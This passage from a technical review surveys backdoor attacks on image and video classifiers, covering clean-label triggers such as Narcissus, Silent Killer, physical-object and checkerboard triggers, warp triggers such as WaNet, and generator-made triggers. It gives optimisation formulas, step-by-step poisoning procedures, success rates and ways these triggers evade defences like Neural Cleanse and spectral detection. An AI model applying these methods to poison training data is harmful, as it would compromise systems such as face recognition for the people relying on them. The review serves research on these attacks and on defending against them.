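over videos $x_i$ from all the other classes. This is a targeted universal perturbation confined to a small area, where it may take any colours, so no perturbation budget applies. The other place is the target-class videos themselves, which get faint noise of up to 16 levels before the patch goes on. One version of the noise raises the loss on the video's own class, as in the image attack. The alternative pushes the model's class probabilities towards being equal, so that the video does not look like any class in particular.

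The researchers tested every combination of trigger and noise on UCF-101 and on HMDB-51, a similar collection with 51 classes:

| Trigger | No noise: UCF-101 / HMDB-51 | Noise against the true class: UCF-101 / HMDB-51 | Noise towards equal probabilities: UCF-101 / HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 1.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Random pattern | 2.2% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 4.1% | 1.7% / 0.0% |
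| Universal patch | 61.1% / 69.2% | 82.2% / 81.0% | 76.9% / 81.7% |

Noise had almost no effect with a fixed or random pattern, but it raised the universal patch's success rate by 12 to 21 percentage points. The patch therefore accounts for most of the effect. However, the comparison does not include the same patch on an unpoisoned model. The researchers designed the patch to fool such a model, so some of the 61.1% success rate may not depend on poisoning.

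The effect of the poisoning rate also suggests that the patch relies on features of the target class. The attack's success rate stayed above 60% when the attacker poisoned 20% to 70% of the class's videos, but fell to nearly zero when all of them were poisoned. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model with too few clean videos learns the class from other cues, so it never learns the features that the patch imitates.

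The patch was easy to detect inside the network. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues removed 29 of 30 poisoned videos that carried the patch alone and 28 of 30 that carried both patch and noise, but only 12 of 30 that had noise without the universal patch. AdvDoor's universal perturbation, by contrast, evaded most detection. This may be because AdvDoor adds its trigger to pictures from other classes, while the video attack adds its patch to examples already in the target class, which may push their activations well beyond the usual range.

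### Narcissus and the inside of the target class

Both attacks require data from many classes, to train the surrogate and, for the video patch, to compute the trigger. Someone who contributes photographs of their own face to a recognition dataset may have no access to the other people's photographs. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, designed a trigger for an attacker in this position, who knows only the target class:

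$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,t\big).$$

The sum runs over $D_t$, the attacker's images of the target class. The surrogate already classifies these correctly, so the perturbation can only make it more confident. Zeng and colleagues describe such a trigger as pointing towards the inside of the class. They argue that this direction depends mainly on what the target-class images have in common and less on where the class borders other classes, which is why the attacker doesn't need images from those classes.

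The attacker trains a surrogate network on public pictures that suit the same task but show other classes, such as other people's faces, and then fine-tunes it on the target class for five rounds. The attacker computes the trigger in a thousand gradient steps and adds it to a few correctly labelled pictures. The attack does not try to spoil the pictures' original content. Its designers think earlier clean-label attacks were weak because their triggers were chosen without regard to the target class, so a network needed many examples to learn them.

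On CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images gave a 97.4% success rate, compared with 3.2% for Turner and colleagues' method and 88.1% for a BadNets patch on relabelled images. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 50 poisoned images gave 85.8%, compared with 1.7% for Turner and colleagues' method. On a set of celebrity faces, three poisoned images gave 99.9%. Earlier clean-label attacks that work against all classes also passed 90% on CIFAR-10, but only when Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class. Accuracy on clean images of that class then fell from 94% to about 85%, which a user could notice by checking each class.

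The surrogate did not need to match the victim's network. Across nine combinations of three network designs, the attack's success rate ranged from 82% to 100%, and the surrogate that classified best generally produced the best trigger. The trigger contained a lot of fine-grained noise, and a detector that looks for such noise caught every triggered picture. When the attackers restricted the trigger to smooth patterns, the detection rate fell to 59%. The smooth trigger had a success rate of 90.3%, with 0.8% of the training set poisoned instead of 0.05%.

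These success rates also depend on a stronger trigger at test time. Poisoning changes the training pictures by at most 16 levels, but the attacker triples the trigger's strength on test pictures, to a maximum of 48 levels. Zeng and colleagues justify this by saying that people check test inputs less closely than training data. The patches in the earlier attacks they used for comparison changed test pictures by up to 255 levels, but covered only part of the picture.

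### Gradient alignment

Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, limited the trigger to 16 levels in both training and testing on CIFAR-10. They first tried the simplest approach, computing a universal perturbation that pushes one source class into the target class and adding it to correctly labelled target-class pictures. On handwritten digits, with a looser limit of 64 levels and 1% of the training set poisoned, this succeeded 78.7% of the time on average over all 90 pairs of digits. But it worked on only 24.7% of test pictures when the attacker wanted a 3 read as a 1, and on 26.5% for a 0 read as a 4. They suspect that in the failed cases the target digit was so easy to recognise that the network could learn it without relying on the trigger. An attacker cannot easily tell in advance which pairs will fail.

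Their remedy, gradient alignment, adjusts the poisoned pictures so that training on them also trains the backdoor. The attacker wants to lower a loss that the victim never computes, that of triggered source-class pictures under the target label:

$$L_a=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}L\big(f_\theta(x_m+\delta),\,t\big).$$

The victim does lower the loss on the poisoned target-class pictures, each of which has its own perturbation $\delta_n$:

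$$L_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_n+\delta_n),\,t\big).$$

A small training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned pictures moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L_v$, which changes the attacker's loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_a\cdot\nabla_\theta L_v$. If the two gradients point the same way, each such step also strengthens the backdoor. The attacker therefore minimises

$$A=1-\frac{\nabla_\theta L_v\cdot\nabla_\theta L_a}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_v\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_a\rVert},$$

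which is 0 when the gradients have the same direction, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on clean data, compute the universal perturbation $\delta$ on it, and compute the gradient of $L_a$.
2. Choose the target-class pictures with the largest gradients, and start each $\delta_n$ at $\delta$.
3. Compute the gradient of $L_v$ with the current perturbations, and change every $\delta_n$ in the direction that lowers $A$.
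4. Clip each $\delta_n$ to the budget and return to the third step.

The victim trains on the pictures with their separate perturbations $\delta_n$. At test time, the attacker uses the original $\delta$.

Lederer and colleagues compared the attack with and without alignment, using 24 random class pairs for CIFAR-10. They also reran Narcissus without its stronger test trigger:

| Attack, 1% of the data poisoned | Digits, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
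|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation alone | 78.7% | 82.4% | 96.3% | 94.1% |
| With gradient alignment | 97.0% | 90.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Narcissus, trigger held to 16 levels | – | 59.1% | 77.6% | 85.0% |

Alignment helped most where the plain perturbation was least reliable. On ResNet-18, Narcissus scored far below the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues reported, even though this test used 20 times as many poisoned images. The tripled trigger therefore probably accounts for much of the original figure. The comparison still favours Silent Killer because its trigger has to work on only one source class, for which the attacker optimises it, while the Narcissus trigger has to work on every class.

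Lederer and colleagues followed Sleeper Agent, a 2022 backdoor attack by Souri and colleagues, in using gradient alignment. Sleeper Agent's trigger was an arbitrary coloured patch, so they could test what optimising the trigger adds when both attacks use alignment. With a universal perturbation confined to a patch of the same size, the success rate rose from 57% to 96% on ResNet-18, from 25% to 97% on VGG11 and from 15% to 42% on MobileNetV2. The full version of Sleeper Agent, which retrains its surrogate repeatedly and uses several networks at once, still did better on MobileNetV2, at 76%. The search for a universal patch had gone badly on that network.

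Silent Killer also worked fairly well when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures. Its success rate was between 77% and 96% for five of the six combinations, and 32% for a MobileNetV2 surrogate with a ResNet-18 victim.

### Real objects as triggers

Sometimes the attacker cannot optimise the trigger. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses ordinary objects as triggers, including sunglasses, a tennis ball and a phone. An employee might put on a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system identifies the employee as the chief executive. The poisoned training images are correctly labelled pictures of the target class with faint noise added, and they do not show the object. The attacker computes the noise by gradient alignment against real photographs of the source class with the object.

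The victim in these experiments fine-tunes a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. When the victim updated the whole network, about 30 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 99.1% for the sunglasses, 75.3% for a tennis ball beside a cat and 61.5% for a phone beside a cat. The method of Turner and colleagues, with a digital image of the object as its trigger, did not exceed 1%. Dao and colleagues argue that a network can memorise a digital pattern that never changes, but has to learn the general appearance of a real object because its size, position and lighting vary. For the tennis ball and phone, alignment did slightly better than adding the same number of relabelled photographs of the real object, which gave 73.0% and 56.4%.

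For the tennis ball, they also varied the poisoned share of the target class and the noise budget:

| Poisoned share of the target class | Budget 4/255 | Budget 16/255 | Budget 48/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 87.1% |

In this test, poisoning more images helped the attack more than strengthening the noise. When the attacker poisoned at least a fifth of the class, the largest noise budget did worse than the middle one. Dao and colleagues suspect that very strong noise makes the trigger's features harder to learn.

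The attack transferred badly from a single surrogate, with success never exceeding 2.4% when the victim used a different network. When the attacker computed the noise on four designs together, success was between 87% and 94% on three of them and 37% on the fourth. Silent Killer transferred much better with a single surrogate. One reason may be that its trigger is a universal perturbation, which often fools several networks before any poisoning, whereas a tennis ball does not. The experiments also differ in other ways, such as Silent Killer's use of small training images.

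### Conditions under which a clean-label trigger must work

These attacks rest on intuitions about what a network will find easy to learn. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, proved that low loss on the poisoned training set implies a working backdoor under certain conditions. Write $g_t$ for the probability that a benign network gives the target class, $f_t$ for the same probability from the victim's network, and $\delta(x)$ for the trigger, which may vary from picture to picture. The conditions are:

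1. The trigger is adversarial noise for the benign network, so $g_t(x+\delta(x))$ is close to zero on target-class pictures.
2. The trigger looks much the same on pictures of every class. A single fixed pattern meets this condition exactly.
3. The trigger is a shortcut. What poisoning adds to the target-class probability, $f_t-g_t$, is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for a picture with the trigger on it.

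If the victim's network fits the poisoned pictures, $f_t$ is high on them. The first condition keeps $g_t$ low on the same pictures, so poisoning must have created the difference. By the third condition, that difference depends on the trigger and hardly at all on the picture underneath. By the second, pictures from other classes carry much the same trigger, so the network gives them a high target-class probability too. The theorem bounds the share of triggered pictures on which the backdoor fails by roughly

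$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\times\text{the average loss on the poisoned training set},$$

where $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the target class. Further terms shrink as the dataset grows and as the conditions hold more exactly.

The first condition is a precise version of Turner and colleagues' idea that a picture's own content must stop predicting its label, but here the noise is itself the trigger. Yu and colleagues built an attack on this basis, combining adversarial noise with a type of easily learned noise that other researchers had used to ruin a model's general accuracy. Narcissus does the opposite of what the first condition requires, because its trigger makes a benign network more confident in the target class. A victim's network could therefore fit the poisoned pictures without learning anything new about the trigger. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, the theorem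 does not rule out Narcissus, but it does not explain why Narcissus works.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

Later clean-label attacks add further kinds of optimisation. Hybrid (2025) suppresses some of an image's frequencies and combines this with multiple triggers. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) deals with training sets that include generated images, and places the trigger in the compressed representation from which an image generator produces them.

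*Checkerboard*, published in May 2026, tests whether such optimisation is necessary. Its trigger makes alternate pixels slightly brighter and darker, like the squares of a chessboard, and the attacker needs neither a model nor any pictures to design it. The pattern comes from looking for the change $\delta$ that stands out most from the natural variation between pictures. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural pictures, which describes how their pixel values vary together, the attacker wants to maximise

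$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

This expression is large when $\delta$ points in a direction along which natural pictures vary little. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. The derivation therefore replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a simple model that grows with the differences between neighbours, and restricts the trigger to changes in brightness. A pattern that changes sign at every pixel then exactly maximises the simplified expression.

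The experiments compared this trigger with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. In the matched test, every attacker could poison 20 pictures and change them by at most 10 levels. The other test allowed 500 poisoned pictures and used the earlier attacks' original published settings, with a checkerboard of 16 levels.

| Attack | 20 pictures, 10 levels | Same, test trigger 1.5 times stronger | 500 pictures, published settings |
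|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.5% | 23.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues (Narcissus) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 50.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 10.2% | 11.7% | 93.1% |
| Hybrid | 7.0% | 8.2% | 90.5% |
| *Checkerboard* | 95.7% | 99.8% | 100% |

The matched test is severe for attacks tuned for larger budgets, and it prevents Narcissus from tripling its trigger at test time. That does not explain why Narcissus reached only 50.1% with 500 pictures, when the Narcissus paper reports 97.4% with 25. The target class was different, which may matter, but the gap suggests that an optimised trigger's success depends heavily on details of the set-up.

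The checkerboard had little effect as an adversarial perturbation. On models trained without poison, it produced the target class for at most 5.2% of pictures, so nearly all of its success came from training. That success depended heavily on the exact pattern. Under the same budget, a random arrangement of bright and dark pixels reached a success rate of 4.2%, and a checkerboard of two-by-two-pixel squares reached 33.9%. The same derivation using the measured covariance of CIFAR-10, with the trigger again restricted to brightness, gave an irregular pattern that reached 93.5%.

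The advantage was smaller on large photographs and on other kinds of network. On 100 classes of ImageNet, with 520 poisoned pictures (40% of the target class) and a budget of 16 levels, the checkerboard reached a success rate of 83.8%, compared with 57.7% for COMBAT, which makes its triggers with a trained generator. On two transformer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned pictures gave success rates of 50.2% and 35.8%. Blurring also removes a pattern this fine, and a moderate blur reduced success on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. An attacker who expected the blur could bring success back to between 51% and 71% by switching to two-by-two squares and poisoning 100 pictures.

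## Triggers that warp an image instead of adding a pattern

Most of the triggers described so far, from yellow squares to checkerboards, add a pattern to the image. An attacker can instead move the pixels that are already there. Researchers first tried this with adversarial examples. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) fooled ordinary classifiers by warping images slightly. The WaNet backdoor uses a slight warp as its trigger.

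### Adversarial examples that move pixels

The attack of Xiao and colleagues searches for a flow field, which holds a small displacement $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$ for every pixel $i$ of the altered picture. The displacement points from that pixel to the place in the original picture from which it takes its value. That place usually falls between pixels, so the attacker uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

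$$x'_i=\sum_{q} x_q\,\big(1-|u_i+\Delta u_i-u_q|\big)\big(1-|v_i+\Delta v_i-v_q|\big).$$

Here $(u_i,v_i)$ is the position of pixel $i$, and $q$ runs over the four neighbours of the sampling point. Because the formula is differentiable, the attacker can compute how each displacement affects the classifier's scores and search by gradient, as in PGD. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x')+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

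The first term falls to zero once the target class has the highest score. The second compares each pixel's displacement with those of its neighbours $N(p)$. It is zero when the whole picture shifts by the same amount and large when neighbouring pixels are pulled apart. The weight $\tau$ was 0.05 in the main experiments.

On CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen label for 99.6% of pictures on one network and 98.8% on another. The displacements were largest near the edges of objects. According to *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the search tends to shuffle pixels within small regions rather than gently bend the whole object, whatever the value of $\tau$.

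Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people larger photographs, each beside its altered version, for two seconds per pair. The participants chose the altered version as more realistic 47% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

### Why a pixel-wise budget measures these changes badly

Take a row of eight grey pixels that crosses a sharp edge from black to white, and move the edge one pixel to the right:

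$$\begin{aligned}\text{before:}\quad & 0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;255,\;255,\;255,\;255\\ \text{after:}\quad & 0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;0,\;255,\;255,\;255\end{aligned}$$

Seven pixels stay the same and the fifth changes by 255, so $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=255$. This is the largest change possible and about 32 times the common budget of 8, although a viewer would hardly notice the edge had moved. If the edge moves by only a fraction $d$ of a pixel, interpolation changes the fifth pixel by $255d$. A budget of 8 therefore limits the movement to about 0.03 of a pixel. The same movement changes nothing in a patch of uniform blue sky. The largest pixel change thus depends as much on how sharp the picture's edges are as on how far the attacker moved them.

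Xiao and colleagues point out that measuring the Euclidean length of the change has the same problem. In a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels with one vertical edge between black and white, moving the edge by a pixel gives a change of length $255\sqrt{32}\approx 1{,}442$. Noise of 8 levels on every pixel has a length of only 256, but it speckles the whole picture.

Colour changes cause a similar mismatch. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, apply a single function $f$ to the colour of every pixel:

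$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)).$$

The attacker assigns a new colour to each point on a coarse grid of colours and interpolates the rest. A smoothness penalty, which Laidlaw and Feizi liken to Xiao and colleagues', makes similar colours change in similar ways. All pixels of one colour change together, so shapes and shading survive. Laidlaw and Feizi found that each red, green or blue value could change by about 25 levels while the picture remained almost indistinguishable from the original. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut a network's accuracy from 92.2% to 5.9%. A version that worked in a colour space closer to human perception cut it to 3.0%.

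They also trained networks against one kind of change and tested them against others:

| Network trained against | Clean pictures | Additive noise, 8 levels | Colour change | Moved pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Additive noise | 84.8% | 30.6% | 50.6% | 16.0% |
| Colour change | 88.7% | 5.7% | 45.8% | 3.6% |
| Moved pixels | 82.7% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 26.2% |

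Training against additive noise helped considerably against colour changes but less against moved pixels, and training against moved pixels gave almost no protection from noise. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that noise and colour changes have more in common because both alter each pixel in place. A network that resists every change within a per-pixel limit may therefore still fail on other changes that are just as hard for people to see.

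A backdoor trigger that warps the image can't be ranked against a universal perturbation by giving both the same perturbation budget. Asking people to look at the images is a more direct test, and WaNet did this.

### How WaNet builds its warp

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, assume an attacker who trains the whole model and then delivers it to a customer. The attacker chooses one warp before training and uses it on every poisoned sample and every triggered test picture. It is built in these steps:

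1. Place a grid of $k\times k$ control points over the picture, with $k=4$ in the experiments. Give each point a random horizontal and a random vertical displacement between −1 and 1.
2. Divide all the displacements by their average size and multiply them by a strength $s$, which was 0.5.
3. Use bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves between the points, to turn the 16 displacements into one for every pixel.
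4. Clip any displacement that would take a value from outside the picture.
5. Resample the picture with bilinear interpolation, as in the attack of Xiao and colleagues.

The first four steps give the warping field

$$M=\phi\big(\uparrow(\psi(\mathrm{rand}_{[-1,1]}(k,k,2))\times s)\big),$$

where $\psi$ divides by the average size, $\uparrow$ interpolates and $\phi$ clips. The trigger is $T(x)=W(x,M)$, with $W$ for the resampling. If the displacements are in pixels, as the description of the resampling implies, a control point moves by half a pixel on average in each direction. By the arithmetic above, half a pixel changes a black-and-white edge by about 128 levels, or 16 times a budget of 8. Edges in photographs are usually softer than that.

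Nguyen and Tran rejected simpler transformations, such as rotation. A camera held at a slightly different angle produces the same change, so a clean photograph could carry the trigger by accident. This matters less for adversarial examples, which only have to fool the model once. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, had already fooled networks using only rotations and translations.

The warp also has to be strong enough for the network to learn. When $k$ or $s$ was very small, the poisoned images looked like clean ones with wrong labels, and the network treated them as labelling errors. The attack success rate rose as either setting increased and levelled off near 100%. The researchers judged the warp almost invisible for $k$ below 6 and $s$ below 0.75.

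### The noise mode

Training on warped and relabelled pictures alone produced a working backdoor, but the network had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran discovered this with Neural Cleanse, a defence based on trigger inversion, which searches for the smallest pattern that sends clean pictures to a given class. For a clean network and the class "airplane", the search returned a large airplane-like shape. For the backdoored network, it returned a suspiciously small pattern of a few scattered points. These points were an alternative trigger, the kind studied in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026).

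Their remedy is to show the network other warps during training and keep the correct labels on those pictures. For each training picture, the attacker picks one of three treatments at random:

$$(x,y)\to\begin{cases}(x,\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\ (W(x,M),\;t) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\ (W(x,\,M+\text{noise}),\;y) & \text{with probability } 0.2\end{cases}$$

The last line is the noise mode, whose images also carry traces of resampling, so the network can no longer treat just any such trace as a sign of the target class. With this change, the pattern Neural Cleanse found looked much like the one for a clean network.

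The stated purpose of the noise mode is to keep any warp other than $M$ from changing the network's answer, but the mode trains on only one kind of warp. Each noise picture combines the trigger's own warp with a separate random displacement for every pixel. These displacements are uniform between −1 and 1 in the formula, although the text calls the noise Gaussian. The network therefore learns to ignore a roughened copy of the trigger, which doesn't establish that it would also ignore a different smooth warp.

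### Success rates and human inspection

Nguyen and Tran tested one version of the attack with a single target class and another that moves every class to the next one:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean pictures | Attack success, one target class | Accuracy on noise-mode pictures | Attack success, each class to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.52% | 99.86% | 98.20% | 95.90% |
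| CIFAR-10 | 94.15% | 99.55% | 93.55% | 93.36% |
| Traffic signs | 98.97% | 98.78% | 98.01% | 98.31% |
| Celebrity faces, 8 classes | 78.99% | 99.33% | 76.74% | 78.58% |

The 78.58% for faces is low because the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one, and in that version it classified only 78.73% of clean faces correctly. The backdoor therefore worked on nearly every face that the network could classify.

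The attack also worked on images recaptured with a camera. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean ones correctly and gave the attacker's label to 96% of the warped ones. The attacker still has to warp the picture digitally before displaying it, so the test doesn't show that the trigger can be applied to a physical object, the way a sticker can be put on a stop sign.

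For the human test, 40 people looked at 25 traffic-sign pictures and altered copies of them, and judged whether each was genuine. They had first learned how the attack worked. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test for four earlier triggers:

| Trigger | Altered pictures judged genuine | Clean pictures judged altered | All wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended image | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
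| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp was much harder to spot than any of the other triggers. But participants still caught 61% of the warped pictures, so Nguyen and Tran overstate the result when they conclude that people cannot detect the warp. Some pictures were recognizable because round signs were not quite round or straight edges curved slightly. Warps may be harder to hide in traffic signs because everyone knows what shape the signs should be. The test also left out the faint universal perturbations of Liao and colleagues and of AdvDoor, which would have been closer competitors than a patch or a reflection.

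### Defences built for other triggers

WaNet models trained with the noise mode passed Neural Cleanse on all four datasets, and two even looked less suspicious than clean models. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in the form of a patch, and no single patch reproduces a warp.

STRIP, another defence, blends an incoming picture with clean pictures from other classes. A patch usually survives the blending and keeps producing the same prediction, which lets STRIP detect the picture. Blending destroys the warp, so predictions for warped pictures varied as much as those for clean ones. Heat maps of the regions that influenced a prediction also looked normal, because the warp covers the whole picture rather than one corner.

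Two other defences examine the inside of the network and do not depend on the trigger's shape. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, because these may serve the backdoor. Accuracy on clean pictures was never well above the attack success rate, however many neurons the researchers removed, so pruning could not remove the backdoor without ruining the model. They also applied the spectral method of Tran and colleagues to 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 pictures, and the two groups overlapped completely.

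AdvDoor probably succeeds against such detectors because its trigger already resembles the target class. That explanation does not fit WaNet, whose random warp has no particular connection to the target class. Nguyen and Tran suggest that a few dominant backdoor neurons create the spectral signature in other attacks, and that WaNet has no such neurons. The pruning results are consistent with this. The attacker's control over training may also matter, but Nguyen and Tran did not test the spectral method on a model trained without the noise mode.

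### Whether the idea came from adversarial examples

WaNet closely resembles the attack of Xiao and colleagues. Both use a field of displacements that point back to the original picture, both resample with bilinear interpolation, and both rely on people being bad at noticing small geometric changes. But Nguyen and Tran cite no work on spatially transformed adversarial examples. They took control points from thin-plate splines, a 1977 method for bending a surface smoothly, and they cite *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015), which introduced differentiable warping to deep learning.

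Xiao and colleagues also took their resampling from *Spatial Transformer Networks*, which is enough to explain the techniques the two attacks share. Nguyen and Tran may still have known of the earlier attack, but their paper does not cite it or otherwise show that they drew on it.

Other researchers also separate WaNet from adversarial-example methods. Wu and colleagues list WaNet under slight transformations and AdvDoor under adversarial perturbations. In *LIRA*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021) mention several backdoor attacks that adopted methods for generating adversarial examples, then describe WaNet's warps as "manually designed". WaNet therefore provides no documented support for Wu and colleagues' inference that adversarial examples inspired non-additive triggers.

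Colour changes give another reason for caution about assuming that backdoor triggers were borrowed from adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 backdoor by Bhalerao and colleagues that brightens and dims video frames according to a set function. Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack appeared the same year, and changing brightness is a simple enough idea that the two groups could have had it independently.

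Xiao and colleagues optimise the warp, computing a new flow field for each image against a particular model, and their attack depends on that search. WaNet instead uses a random field that the attacker fixes before the model is trained. Nguyen and Tran trained eight CIFAR-10 models, each with a different random warp, and the average success rate was 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Almost any warp of suitable strength will work because the model learns to respond to it during training.

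*Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) describes a closer adversarial counterpart, a single flow field that is optimised against a model and applied to every picture. Using that field as a trigger would be the warping equivalent of AdvDoor. It could hardly raise WaNet's success rate, which is already near 100%, but it might help an attacker who can poison only a few pictures or cannot change their labels. Warps are now a standard kind of trigger, and *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists them alongside patches and blended patterns.

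### A multiplicative trigger inside an image generator

A more recent non-additive trigger does use an adversarial search. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* introduces InvLBA, an attack on trainers who enlarge a small dataset with generated variations of their own pictures. The generator, Stable Diffusion, converts a picture into a latent, a compressed array of numbers. It adds noise to the latent, removes the noise in steps and converts the result back into a picture. The attacker changes the latent $z$ partway through:

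$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b.$$

The arrays $w$ and $b$ are the same for every picture. Where $w$ is 0.1, it raises a latent value of 2 by 0.2 and a value of 20 by 2, so its effect depends on the picture. The array $b$ adds the same amounts to every picture's latent, but the remaining steps turn both effects into pixel changes that differ from picture to picture.

The attacker chooses $w$ and $b$ by running pictures through this process and lowering a surrogate classifier's loss for the target class:

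$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x'_i),\,t\big),$$

where $x'_i$ is the picture made from the altered latent. Computing gradients through all the noise-removal steps is impractical, so the attacker uses a one-step estimate of the finished picture during the search. When producing the poisoned samples, the attacker also clips the altered latent to within a fixed distance of the original. This is the search for a targeted universal perturbation, with the budget applied to latent values instead of pixels. The multiplicative form itself comes from GIF, a method for enlarging small datasets. WaNet is the reverse case, since its form has an adversarial precedent but its design involves no adversarial search.

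The experiments used six small datasets, with correctly labelled poisoned pictures making up 20% of the target class. InvLBA's success rate averaged 71.7%, ranging from 39.9% on a dataset of 196 car models to 98.3% on a reduced CIFAR-10. Narcissus, the best earlier attack, averaged 25.3% on the original pictures and 18.4% when the dataset included generated ones. The researchers had tuned the earlier attacks to be invisible, and Narcissus reached only 6.9% on the reduced CIFAR-10, so part of the gap is probably due to settings that suited those attacks poorly.

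The researchers explain the advantage with the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which implies that triggers work better when they lower a benign model's confidence in the target class on target-class pictures. On ten classes of ImageNet, that confidence was 0.33 for earlier triggers on natural pictures, 0.45 for earlier triggers on generated pictures and 0.38 for InvLBA. The drop from 0.45 to 0.38 fits InvLBA's lead on generated pictures. But InvLBA also beat the best earlier attack on natural pictures, by 72.4% to 40.9%, even though the confidence was higher for InvLBA. The search also pushes pictures towards the target class, which would normally raise the benign model's confidence. Something else must account for much of the success, perhaps that the changes are easier for a network to learn.

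Neural Cleanse did not detect InvLBA on any of the three datasets tested. Cleaning the pictures with another generative model lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 50%. When 20 people tried to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five, they chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing. The trigger may be hard to spot partly because generated pictures already contain small flaws that can hide it.

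## Triggers produced by a trained generator

PGD and the searches for universal perturbations repeatedly adjust the picture or pattern itself. An attacker can instead train a neural network, called a generator, to output a perturbation for a given picture in a single pass. Researchers first built such generators to make adversarial examples, and from 2020 backdoor attackers used a very similar design to make triggers.

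### Learning to perturb a fixed classifier

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator $G_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, against a classifier that stayed unchanged. Apart from a logarithm around the loss, their targeted attack solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+G_\phi(x_i)),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert G_\phi(x_i)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

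Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator takes a picture and outputs a perturbation.
2. If the perturbation exceeds the budget, the attacker shrinks all of it by the same factor, then adds it to the picture.
3. The attacker runs the classifier on the result and computes the loss towards the target class.
4. The attacker traces the gradient back through the classifier and updates only the generator.

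Once the generator is trained, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. The generator took 0.28 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph, while a strong iterative attack at the time could take several minutes.

Poursaeed and colleagues also made universal perturbations by giving the generator one fixed random pattern instead of pictures. With a budget of 10/255, these produced the target label for 52.0% of pictures, averaged over ten random target classes, while perturbations adapted to each picture reached 89.1% within the same budget. The adapted perturbations contained features of both the target class and the picture. Adapting the trigger to each picture could also help a backdoor attacker evade defences such as Neural Cleanse, which search for one pattern that works on many pictures.

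### Training the classifier as well

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an early trigger generator. Its design comes from generative adversarial networks, which train a generator together with a second network called a discriminator. The attacker replaces the discriminator with the model that will carry the backdoor, and trains that model together with the generator. The triggers vary in pattern and position but do not depend on the picture they are added to.

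*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) makes the trigger depend on the picture. It was published a few months before WaNet and likewise assumes that the attacker fully controls training. For each picture $x$, a trained generator outputs a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so the triggered picture is $(1-m)x+mp$. The attack has no perturbation budget, and Nguyen and Tran concede that the patterns look unnatural.

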